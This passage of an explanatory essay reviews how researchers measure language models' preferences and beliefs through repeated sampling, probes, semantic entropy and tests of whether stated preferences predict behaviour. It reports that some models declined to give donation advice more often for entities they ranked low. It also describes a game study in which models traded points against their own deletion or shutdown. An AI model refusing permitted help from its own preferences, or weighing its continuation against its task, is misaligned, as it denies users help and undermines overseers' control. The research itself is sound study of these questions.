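The model failed badly when the experimenters added a deadline to a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, mostly depending on where that option appeared in the prompt. A model can therefore lack a coherent preference even when experimenters can read and manipulate an internal signal for its choice. This failure was common among the 29 other models they tested, although several leading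 ones were coherent in 95% to 100% of cases.

As with the probes in *Utility Engineering*, a probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the preference. The online report *models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the example of a model that happens to prefer mathematics problems, and suggests changing the context so that the model prefers other tasks. A probe that detects mathematics will then make wrong predictions, while one that detects the model's evaluation should still be accurate.

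*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) runs this test on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The experimenters had each model choose between two tasks at a time and fitted a utility to each task, as in *Utility Engineering*. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activity at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, adjusted it on 1,000 and tested it on another 1,000. They also tried to predict the utilities from the tasks' text alone, to check that the probe wasn't relying only on the tasks' content.

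The probe's scores followed the model's preferences as they changed across prompts and situations. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction also changed which task it chose. *Utility Engineering* had left open whether models use the information that a probe detects, and the steering result shows that at least one model does.

But the same experiments make it harder to call the preference lasting. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that a probe trained on the usual helpful assistant also predicts and steers the choices of very different characters played by the same model. The model seems to represent how much the current character favours a task in much the same way for every character. That representation may be a permanent feature of the weights, but the rankings it contains change with the character.

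If the researcher found such a direction in her own model, she could use it to score writing metaphors and alphabetizing a list before asking the model to choose. A higher score for metaphors would be evidence that her 14 to 6 split reflected more than the wording of the question. She would then have to repeat the measurement with different system prompts. If metaphors scored higher when the model played a poet and alphabetizing scored higher when it played a clerk, she would have found how the model represents a preference, but the preference itself would depend on the character.

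## Whether the most frequent answer is a belief

Few researchers can search a model's internal activity for a preference, so most rely on its modal answer, the one it gives most often. If a model chooses writing metaphors over alphabetizing a list in 14 of 20 samples, they may say it believes it prefers writing metaphors. This inference draws heavily on research on factual errors, where asking a model the same question repeatedly has proved useful.

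### Agreement as a sign of knowledge

Language models sometimes invent facts, which is called hallucination. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed a way to detect this without looking anything up. They reasoned that if a model has learned about a subject, its repeated answers should contain the same facts, while invented details should vary. For example, "Lionel Messi is a" has one obvious continuation, "footballer", but "John Smith is a" has many.

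SelfCheckGPT used repeated sampling to look for false sentences in 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had found something wrong in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The paper compared each passage with 20 more samples drawn at temperature 1. In the most successful version, a language model judged whether each sample supported each sentence, and sentences with little support counted as suspect. The average precision in finding false sentences was 93%, compared with 73% for a random order and at most 88% for measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. For finding true sentences, it was 67%, compared with 27% for a random order. Agreement was therefore good evidence of truth, but a fair number of well-supported sentences were still false.

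Two samples can agree in different words, which a simple comparison would miss. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sorting a model's answers into clusters. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. If P(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c, then

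semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose ten answers all name Paris, but four use one wording and three use each of two others. The entropy over wordings is 1.09, which suggests serious doubt, while the semantic entropy is 0. In a real case, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If its answers split 7 to 3, their semantic entropy would be 0.61, the same as for 14 metaphors and 6 lists.

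Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and task, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. They took this as a sign that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier researchers had argued.

The results don't require that conclusion. A measure can predict whether an answer is right without measuring the model's confidence in it. The length of a question, for example, might predict errors, but it doesn't show how confident the model is.

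### Wrong in the same way every time

Agreement among people counts as evidence under certain conditions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) attributes two of these to the 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet: each voter must do better than chance, and the voters' errors must not be highly correlated. If 21 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 83% of the time.

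Voting would work equally well on samples from a model with a 60% chance of being right on every question. But another model might always be right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy would be the same, but voting wouldn't help, and its samples would be as unanimous when wrong as when right.

Real models make both kinds of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the others. Part of this gap follows from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones.

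The low temperature probably inflated the number of self-consistent errors. A one-word answer with a probability of 80% at temperature 1 has a probability of 94% at 0.5. It would then come up 15 times in a row about 40% of the time, instead of about 4%.

High agreement on wrong answers also occurs at temperature 1. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those sets the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The data came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version, so the 48% is a rough figure. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, and the two models were equally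 accurate.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but they can repeat the remaining ones just as consistently. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 97.4% of the 77 questions on an official law school admission test at the first attempt. The leading models' few errors typically recurred in all five samples. Trusting unanimous answers would have worked well on that test, mainly because almost all the answers were right.

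Reasoning before the answer seems to make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Each model answered each question eight times. If n of the answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then the chance that two wrong answers match is

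C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

If four of five wrong answers are identical, C is 12/20, or 0.6. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the smaller model's average C from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning raised C in all ten combinations of model and test, and the result held when Althoubi compared only problems the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The models also became more accurate, with the share of problems they got right less than half the time falling from 37% to 14% on average. A model that reasons is therefore wrong less often, but asking it the same question repeatedly is less likely to reveal its remaining errors.

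An invented claim can also make the next one look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for an invented claim that directly followed another than for the first in a series. Once the first claim is in the text, the model can continue from it, just as its earlier answer of "metaphors" influences its answer about limericks.

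A confident error doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that models consistently answered correctly. When they added a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, some of the answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors came with high certainty, meaning above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Many of the same confident errors came back with a second introduction, about two students taking a test, so they were not just noise. For a Llama model on one set of trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors made with either introduction occurred with both, compared with about 4% expected by chance.

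These models can thus confidently give one answer to a plain question and a different one after an irrelevant introduction. If the question is factual, a researcher can look up the answer and conclude that the model knew it but made a mistake. If the same thing happened with metaphors and lists, she would have two modal answers and no such way to choose between them.

### When there is no fact to check

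Ding could count confident errors because the science questions had an answer key. No answer key exists for a model's preferences, so a researcher can measure how often the model's answers agree but not how often the most frequent answer is correct.

The spread of the answers also means something different for preferences than for facts. A battle has only one date, so a model that names two dates equally often lacks information, whereas a model that picks tea and coffee equally often may simply be indifferent. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method doesn't distinguish uncertainty caused by limited information from variation in the subject itself. This limitation matters little for most trivia questions, but it is the main difficulty with preferences.

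Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem either, though it often helps with facts because different models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) similarly argues that resampling one model reproduces its errors, which limits its accuracy compared with a panel of models whose errors differ. But models can have different preferences without either being wrong, as when one prefers metaphors and another prefers lists.

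Huang, Diggans and colleagues show that models with stable answers can still disagree widely. They gave each model a description of a traveller and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each of 300 airports. Each sample was therefore a full list of probabilities, which helps explain why the leading destinations settled after only a few samples. Yet the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama agreed on the top destination for only about 30% of the 20 travellers, and the 70-billion and 8-billion versions agreed for 5%. A modal answer that settles quickly shows what one model tends to produce, but another model may settle just as quickly on a different answer.

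These questions were about imaginary travellers, not the models' own tastes. Huang, Diggans and colleagues point out that in many such cases the true distribution cannot be observed, even in principle, so researchers can examine only whether the answers are stable and well structured. A model's own preferences raise an additional problem, because "I would rather write metaphors" can be either a choice or a report, however stable the answer is. A choice is neither true nor false, so there is no belief to identify. If the answer is a report, the model may believe it and still be wrong, like someone who sincerely says she prefers opera but only ever listens to pop.

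### From token probabilities to degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a statement a credence. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally, and that models could plausibly have them, although the evidence is inconclusive. Other researchers have shown that a probe can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but the model might not use that information as a belief, and the information need not come in degrees.

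If models have credences, researchers still need a rule for reading them from the outputs. Suppose a model answers "Would you rather write metaphors than alphabetize a list?" with "Yes" 50% of the time and with "yes" or "sure" a combined 15% of the time. It answers "No" 15% of the time, "probably" 12% and "unsure" 5%, and the remaining 3% of its answers are irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Keeling and Street consider three rules, each of which would give this model a different credence.

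| Rule | Credence that it prefers metaphors | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Leaves out "yes" and "sure", which mean the same |
| Additive: the total for every affirmative token | 0.65 | The totals for yes and no add up to 0.80, not 1 |
| Normalised: the affirmative total divided by the total for yes and no | 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 | Ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express a view |

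The additive rule corrects the simple one by grouping tokens with the same meaning, much as semantic entropy does. But it then gives a credence of 0.65 that the model prefers metaphors and 0.15 that it does not, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The normalised rule fixes this by discarding every other token. This is reasonable for "triangle", which expresses no view on the question, but not for "probably".

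Including "probably" adds a second scale, because the word itself expresses moderate confidence and the model also has a 12% chance of saying it. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two into one number. A researcher could count "probably" as 0.75 and "unsure" as 0.5, then average the answers, weighted by how often each appears. But this assumes that a model with a 65% chance of saying a plain yes is 65% sure, which is what the rule was meant to establish.

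Rewording the question, for example as "Is it true that you would rather write metaphors?", may change the probabilities, so any such rule would also have to specify which wording reveals the credence. Averaging over many wordings would avoid favouring one, but Keeling and Street say this would need its own theoretical justification.

They are somewhat more hopeful about repeated sampling. With undistorted sampling settings, the distribution of answers might track a model's confidence, as a person who is about 95% sure might say 94% one day and 96% the next. But their objection about the missing mechanism still applies. For one-word answers, sampling also has the same difficulties described above, because the answer frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of samples grows.

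To find a mechanism, researchers would need to identify an internal state that represents confidence, change it, and see whether the answers shift accordingly. The steering experiments on Gemma did something like this for preferences. The state identified there might explain how often the model gives each answer. But it changed with the character the model was playing, so it would support calling the most frequent answer that character's preference more than the model's own.

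### Modal answers that contradict each other

Even if every sample were sincere and consistent, the most frequent answers might not be. Suppose a model thinks aloud before choosing and settles on each of three rankings of metaphors, lists and limericks in a third of its replies.

| Ranking, best first | Metaphors or list? | List or limericks? | Limericks or metaphors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors, list, limericks | Metaphors | List | Metaphors |
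| List, limericks, metaphors | List | List | Limericks |
| Limericks, metaphors, list | Metaphors | Limericks | Limericks |
| **Modal answer** | **Metaphors** | **List** | **Limericks** |

Each modal answer matches two-thirds of the samples. Together, the modal answers rank metaphors above the list, the list above limericks, and limericks above metaphors, but none of the replies contains this cycle. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, in an essay on majority decisions.

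In Thurstone's model, the option with the higher average value always wins more than half the time, so the modal answers can't go in a circle. They can in a mixture of rankings, and the three proportions here are just within the triangle inequality that such a mixture must satisfy, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A circle in the modal answers is therefore evidence against one fixed set of average values, but each reply may still have followed a ranking.

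The same thing can happen with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a third of the replies say the model would enjoy writing both metaphors and limericks, a third say only metaphors, and a third say only limericks. Then two-thirds of the replies say yes to metaphors and two-thirds to limericks, but only a third say yes to both. The most frequent answers are therefore that the model would enjoy metaphors and would enjoy limericks, but would not enjoy both.

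Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) showed that a different voting rule won't generally solve this problem. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, treats all individuals equally, and decides every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone. The theorem is about groups of people, but it applies equally to a set of samples.

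Large majorities make contradictions less likely. If at least 75% of replies say yes to metaphors and at least 75% say yes to limericks, then at least half must say yes to both. With the researcher's 70% on each question, the minimum is only 40%. The more statements she combines, the larger the majorities must be to guarantee that some replies contain them all. Ten statements could each have 90% support without any reply containing all ten. A profile of a model's values that takes the modal answer to each of ten questions could therefore describe a set of values that the model never expresses together.

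The underlying probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the researcher rounds 2/3 to yes and 1/3 to no.

She could instead ask all the questions in one conversation and find the most common complete set of answers. A set given in a single reply can be consistent throughout, but the example above would produce a three-way tie, and with many questions every set might be unique. The earlier answers would also influence the later ones, so she might be measuring the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said.

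### What the mode leaves out

"Metaphors" could be the most frequent answer in a 51/49 split or a 99/1 split. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* illustrates what is lost by recording only the top answer, using a model that simulates a shopper choosing between two brands of diapers and always picks the more probable one. A price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the choice, so the shopper looks very sensitive to price, but a cut that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 leaves the choice the same, so the shopper looks indifferent to price.

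The paper's solution is to record the token probabilities at the moment of choice instead of the choice itself. It divides each option's probability by the total for all options and averages the results over several replies. The paper proves that this average converges on the same shares as counting choices, as long as the sampling settings don't distort the probabilities.

Recording the probability also requires fewer replies. In the earlier example of a model that opens half of its replies with "creative" and half with "quick", the variance of a single choice is 0.21. The variance of the recorded probability is only 0.0625, all of it from the opening, so a researcher would need less than a third as many replies for the same precision. In the simulated shopping study, the method reduced the computation by a factor of about 20. It doesn't reduce the number of replies needed when long reasoning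 has already settled the choice, because the recorded probability is then always close to 0 or 1.

The paper calls this measure "model belief". It applies the normalised rule to a fixed list of options, so Keeling and Street's objections apply to the name. The paper explains the term as the model's estimate of how likely each possible next token is, which is much less than a belief about shopping or about the model itself. Those objections don't affect the method's value as a more precise way to measure the answer distribution.

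A model's less likely answers can also contain important information. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined wrong answers from nine models. In 16% to 47% of these cases, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. Someone who saw only the final answer would conclude that the model didn't know the fact at all.

For long texts, the most probable answer may not be typical. Suppose a translation system has a 0.1% chance of producing no text and otherwise chooses about equally among 10,000 good translations. Each translation then has a probability of about 0.01%, so empty output is about ten times as likely as any one translation, even though the system produces a good translation 99.9% of the time.

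Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that something similar happens in real translation systems. Earlier researchers had found that the most probable output of such systems was often empty. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 translations of each sentence. On text similar to the training data, the different translations in each set covered only 16% to 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the languages. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, while a standard search for the most probable translation usually produced one that was too short. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the faults critics had blamed on the systems came partly from looking at the most probable translation.

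An essay on what a model values can be worded in as many ways as a translation, so its most probable wording could be just as untypical. Grouping the essays by meaning helps, since thousands of wordings may express the same priorities. Another approach, which Eikema and Aziz recommend, is to choose the sample that is most similar on average to the others. That sample is likely to be representative, unlike the most probable text.

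### When the mode is a good summary

For short answers, the mode is useful because it is the best prediction of the model's next answer. Always guessing "metaphors" will be right 70% of the time, while guessing at random in the same 70/30 proportion will be right only 58% of the time. For one-token answers, the mode also doesn't depend on the temperature, so it is often safer to compare two models' modal answers than their percentages.

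The best argument for relying on the most frequent answer comes from the true-and-error model. If a language model steadily prefers metaphors and independent errors reverse 30% of its answers, the majority of 20 samples will be for metaphors about 95% of the time. The minority answers would then be mistakes, and it would be right to ignore them.

But that argument assumes the steady preference that the researcher is trying to establish. If the minority answers come from a different character or a different line of thought, taking the most frequent answer discards part of what the model is disposed to do. Majority voting also amplifies whichever answer is already most common. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the most common answer in a very large number of samples will almost certainly be wrong. In *When Self-Consistency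 Backfires* (2026), majority voting made two small models less accurate on 57% and 66% of a set of difficult science problems.

With more than two options, the most frequent answer can make up less than half of the total. If a model chooses metaphors 40% of the time, limericks 35% and lists 25%, then 60% of its answers are something other than metaphors. Reporting all three figures takes hardly any more space and shows that metaphors have only a narrow lead. The full distribution also lets another researcher combine the results with those from other wordings, which she can't do if only the most frequent answers are reported.

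The full distribution is no closer to being a belief than the most frequent answer is. Saying "the model is 70% sure that it prefers metaphors" goes as far beyond the 14 answers as saying "the model believes that it prefers metaphors". The word "belief" is easier to defend when one answer wins by a large majority, does so under many wordings, and fits the model's answers to related questions, because a single lasting state would then explain all of them. The researcher's 14 to 6 split under one wording meets none of these conditions. She can report that 14 of 20 answers favoured metaphors at temperature 1, and include the prompt she used.

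## Whether consistent answers predict behaviour in other settings

A disposition should also affect a model's behaviour in other settings, such as the advice it gives or the tasks it picks. Economists call a preference inferred from such choices a revealed preference. Several studies have tested whether models' stated preferences match their revealed ones, but few have tested whether more consistent answers predict behaviour better.

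### Advice, refusals and effort

Stated preferences predict advice very well. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times at temperature 1, and also ranked 36 of the entities directly. Each model's two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities to support. The rankings implied by this advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the pairwise preferences. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

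"Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I give to?" are almost the same question. The models' advice about pairs matched their pairwise preferences more closely than their direct rankings did, so the shared format probably explains some of the agreement. A model might also answer both questions by naming whichever entity it judges more effective, without favouring that entity in any other way.

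Although nobody asked the models to act on their preferences, they declined to give advice more often when they ranked the entities low. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.83. These refusals were common when the prompts didn't push the models to comply. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the choice a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the most preferred quarter.

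The models' preferences hardly predicted their effort. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

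On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no significant difference. But the larger of these tests had only 1,325 attempts for each model's favourite entities and 1,325 for its least favourite. With a success rate of about 70%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 3.5 percentage points between the two, so the test would have missed an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

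These weak results are little evidence against a disposition. Somebody who prefers one charity to another would probably try just as hard on a reading test whichever charity benefited. The study also compares only average preferences, because it pools the five answers to each pair into a single ranking.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to everyday behaviour, because their models had to do the task they picked. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer batch of the same work, models usually picked the shorter one more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The researcher could predict that if her model prefers writing metaphors to alphabetizing, it will avoid long lists more than it avoids long sets of metaphors.

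Having to do the task may affect a model's choice less than it seems. The model names its choice before it does any work, so only the instruction to do the task can influence that choice. For one set of occupational tasks, the experimenters cut replies off after 300 tokens without telling the models, which can't have changed any choice. An experimenter could test whether the instruction matters by offering the same pairs with and without it.

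They also found that models' free writing predicted which questions the models later chose to answer. They first let models write about anything, then had a language model compose questions that would call for similar texts. When the models later chose which of two questions to answer, nearly all of them favoured these "leisure" questions over every category of question that people had posted on Quora. But the leisure questions were the only ones in this comparison that a language model had written. Models generally preferred well-written questions, so the quality of the writing may explain part of the effect.

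Anthropic also measures task preferences before it releases models. For the Claude 4 system card, it asked the model to choose between pairs of tasks and converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The model's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, and it only weakly preferred easy tasks to hard ones. The 2026 cards for Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 also report revealed preferences, which, according to Wang and colleagues, cover five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

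An independent experimenter took ten tasks from the Claude 4 card, the five the model liked most and the five it liked least, and added "do nothing" and "do anything you like". GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between these options in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. With "do nothing" set at zero, each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but its size sometimes differed substantially.

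The agreement in sign is limited evidence, because training to refuse harmful requests would produce the same signs in any format. The disliked tasks included designing a lethal virus and denying the Holocaust, while the liked ones included writing a short poem. A choice between two harmless tasks, such as metaphors and lists, depends on the sizes of the ratings, which were less stable. However, the experimenter found that the rating for two tasks in a row correlated with the sum of their separate ratings, so the ratings carried over to a slightly different question.

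None of these tests of task choice checks whether the pairs with the least spread are the ones that predict behaviour elsewhere.

### General principles and particular cases

People often endorse a principle and then depart from it in a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for the same pattern in models. They wrote 23 general questions, each of which set two principles against each other, and made ten paraphrases of each. They then described specific scenarios in which each option followed one of the principles, and calculated

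deviation = |share favouring a principle in the scenarios − share favouring it in the general questions|

The deviation averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it took no side in 84% of its answers to the general questions, although it did choose sides in the scenarios.

Chance would produce some deviation even if a model's preferences were the same in both settings. With ten paraphrases and five scenarios, for example, a model that favoured each principle half the time throughout would have an average deviation of about 0.22. But on one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1.000. It favoured one principle in every version of the general question and the other in every scenario, so its consistent stated preference predicted the wrong choice every time.

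Some of the deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 answered that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it would steer a self-driving car into one person to avoid five, but not into two. Anyone who thinks saving five justifies one death but not two could give the same answers. Another general question was about what people look for in a partner, while its scenarios told the model to choose a partner in the role of "Peter" or "Kate". Wang and colleagues add that the scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't reveal preferences in the sense of choices with consequences.

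*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using the same 5,144 situations throughout. It tested 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. The models rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, then chose between them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers in both tasks.

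In the median configuration, the ratings predicted 72.8% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings did better than guessing in all 17 configurations and in each of the four collections of situations, though only 10 configurations met the study's full standard of evidence. The 72.8% understates how well the ratings predicted choices when they differed, because a pair with equal ratings counted as half right. If 40% of the pairs had equal ratings, the ratings would have predicted 88% of the other choices.

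This is good evidence that models' evaluations carry over from one type of question to another. It doesn't show whether firmer evaluations carry over better, because each configuration answered every prompt once at temperature 0, which leaves no spread to measure.

### Short answers and long ones

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* tested whether chat models express the same values in one-word choices as in the longer text they often write. For the short answers, models picked one of two actions in everyday dilemmas, and an algorithm inferred which of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy, best explained their picks. For the long answers, the models wrote a fixed number of arguments, putting those closest to their own values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important.

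The next table covers answers with ten arguments. It compares this match with the agreement among the study's ten long answers at a temperature of 0.9. The "instruct" models have gone through post-training.

| Model | Agreement among ten long answers | Correlation between short and long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B base | 0.15 | 0.26 |
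| Llama 3 70B instruct | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2 7B base | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2 7B instruct | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2 72B base | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2 72B instruct | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The paper suggests that low agreement between samples may explain why another model, OLMo 7B, had such a weak correlation between short and long answers. If this were a general rule, models with higher agreement between samples should also be better at matching their short answers. Across these eight models, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.42, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Llama 3 70B base has the lowest agreement between samples but matches its short answers better than half of the other models do.

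Random variation in the long answers can't explain the mismatch either. By the reliability rule for questionnaires, agreement of 0.36 among the long answers would allow a correlation of up to 0.60 with the short answers, if the short answers had no noise. The correlation for Llama 3 8B instruct was only 0.12.

In one dilemma, a computer technician finds illegal content on a client's machine. In short answers, Llama 3 8B instruct consistently chose not to report it, but its long answers often opened with several arguments for reporting. This seems to be a real reversal. In other cases, the order of the arguments may be a poor guide to what a model values, since a writer might open with the most conventional argument instead of the one she cares about most.

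Chetvergov and colleagues also found that the order of values in a model's ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the order in its choices, but only 0.43 with the order in its free answers. A standard questionnaire about values barely predicted the free answers, with a correlation of 0.04. The free-answer figures depend on software that identifies the values in a text, and no configuration had enough free answers with identifiable values to meet the study's standard.

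When the models chose between their own earlier answer and one of the prepared responses, all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own. The median score was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to a model choosing its own answer about nine times in ten. But models often did this even when their free answers expressed different values from their ratings. A preference for familiar phrasing would be enough to explain this.

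### Do firmer preferences predict better?

*Mind the Gap* provides the best evidence that firm preferences carry over to other settings better than weak ones. Models compared 16 values in pairs, then chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the value rankings from its comparisons and its dilemma choices had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the comparisons, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. It also rose markedly across the other models.

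Forced answers to comparisons without a clear preference had apparently obscured the firmer answers. But the models themselves labelled which comparisons were undecided, and the study used deterministic decoding, so nobody knows whether the answers to the dropped comparisons would also have varied most under repeated sampling.

The size of a preference also seems to matter. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) used models' replies to 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. They fitted a Bradley–Terry rating to each value and tested the ratings on replies they had held back. The ratings predicted which value would win in 62.4% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4.

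They then tested four of the models in longer conversations with an automated auditor. The ratings usually predicted which value a model would favour, and were more accurate when the gap between them was large. Grok-4 rated "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint" by 7.10, while GPT-4.1 mini's gap was only 1.73. In a Bradley–Terry model, these gaps imply splits of about 99.9/0.1 and 85/15, so a large gap resembles a low spread. But the gaps come from many different questions, not from repeating one question. The test also covered only 20 pairs of values, with four conversations per pair.

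The ratings did not predict refusals. The researchers took requests that models might or might not refuse and rewrote them to appeal to a model's favourite values. This generally did not change whether the models refused, perhaps because models learn rules for refusing that override their other preferences.

A model's answers can also have a low spread because the model ignores the options. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models pick 1, 2 or 3 in a game where the number picked was the score. In five of the six versions, picking 3 also led to something the model might want to avoid, such as deletion or shutdown. In the sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. The consequence had 11 levels of intensity, starting from none, and each model chose 50 times at every level.

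Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices did not change with the level in any version of the game. Its answers were completely stable, but they give no sign that the model was weighing anything. The prompt set the goal of maximising points, so a model could have ignored the consequences just because it was following instructions.

Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met the study's standard of coherence. To meet it, a model's choices had to change substantially with intensity and always in the same direction, either smoothly or in one clear switch. Another 17 combinations showed weaker trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

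The standard was strict, so the low count doesn't mean that the other 43 combinations lacked any preference. Suppose a model's true chance of picking 3 falls smoothly from 99% at the lowest level to 6% at the highest. With 50 samples per level, random variation would put at least one level out of order about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o's choices about restrictions on its capabilities shifted by 90 percentage points, but the study classed them as a weak trade-off because the shift wasn't regular enough.

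These studies sampled answers in very different ways, and none tested whether a model's most consistent answers best predicted its behaviour in other settings.

| Study | How it sampled | What it did with the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | Five answers per pair at temperature 1 | Pooled them into one ranking |
| Wang and colleagues | Repeated choices at temperature 1 | Pooled them into ratings and curves |
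| Gu and colleagues | Ten paraphrases per general question | Pooled them into a percentage |
| *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* | Ten long answers at temperature 0.9 | Reported agreement for each model, not for each value |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | One answer at temperature 0 | Had none to measure |
| *Mind the Gap* | Deterministic answers | Used "equal" and "depends" instead |
| Hua and colleagues | Four conversations per pair of values | Used gaps between ratings instead |
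| *Beyond Mimicry* | 50 choices at each level | Had no second setting to predict |

### Improvised or sensitive to context?

When a model's stated preference fails to predict its behaviour, the model may have improvised its answers in response to different cues in the two settings. Or it may have a real disposition that depends on the situation, like someone who prefers tea in general but always orders coffee at breakfast.

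Gu and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. They suggest that a model infers from the scenario which principle applies, so a small change to the scenario can lead it to apply a different one. This fits their example of choosing a partner, in which GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the one with the higher income as Kate. If it did the same with other names and incomes, it would be following a lasting rule based on a stereotype, but a single pair of scenarios can't show that it does.

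This explanation can be made to fit any mismatch, because a researcher who has seen the answers can always find some difference between two prompts and call it the relevant context. The explanation becomes testable only if she names the relevant feature beforehand and uses it to predict choices she hasn't seen.

Models' answers also change with some features that seem irrelevant to any sensible preference. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the order of the options affected choices by up to 16 percentage points, and that it had an effect in all 18 configurations they could test for it. Changing the company name had a similar effect on insider trading in the scenario described earlier.

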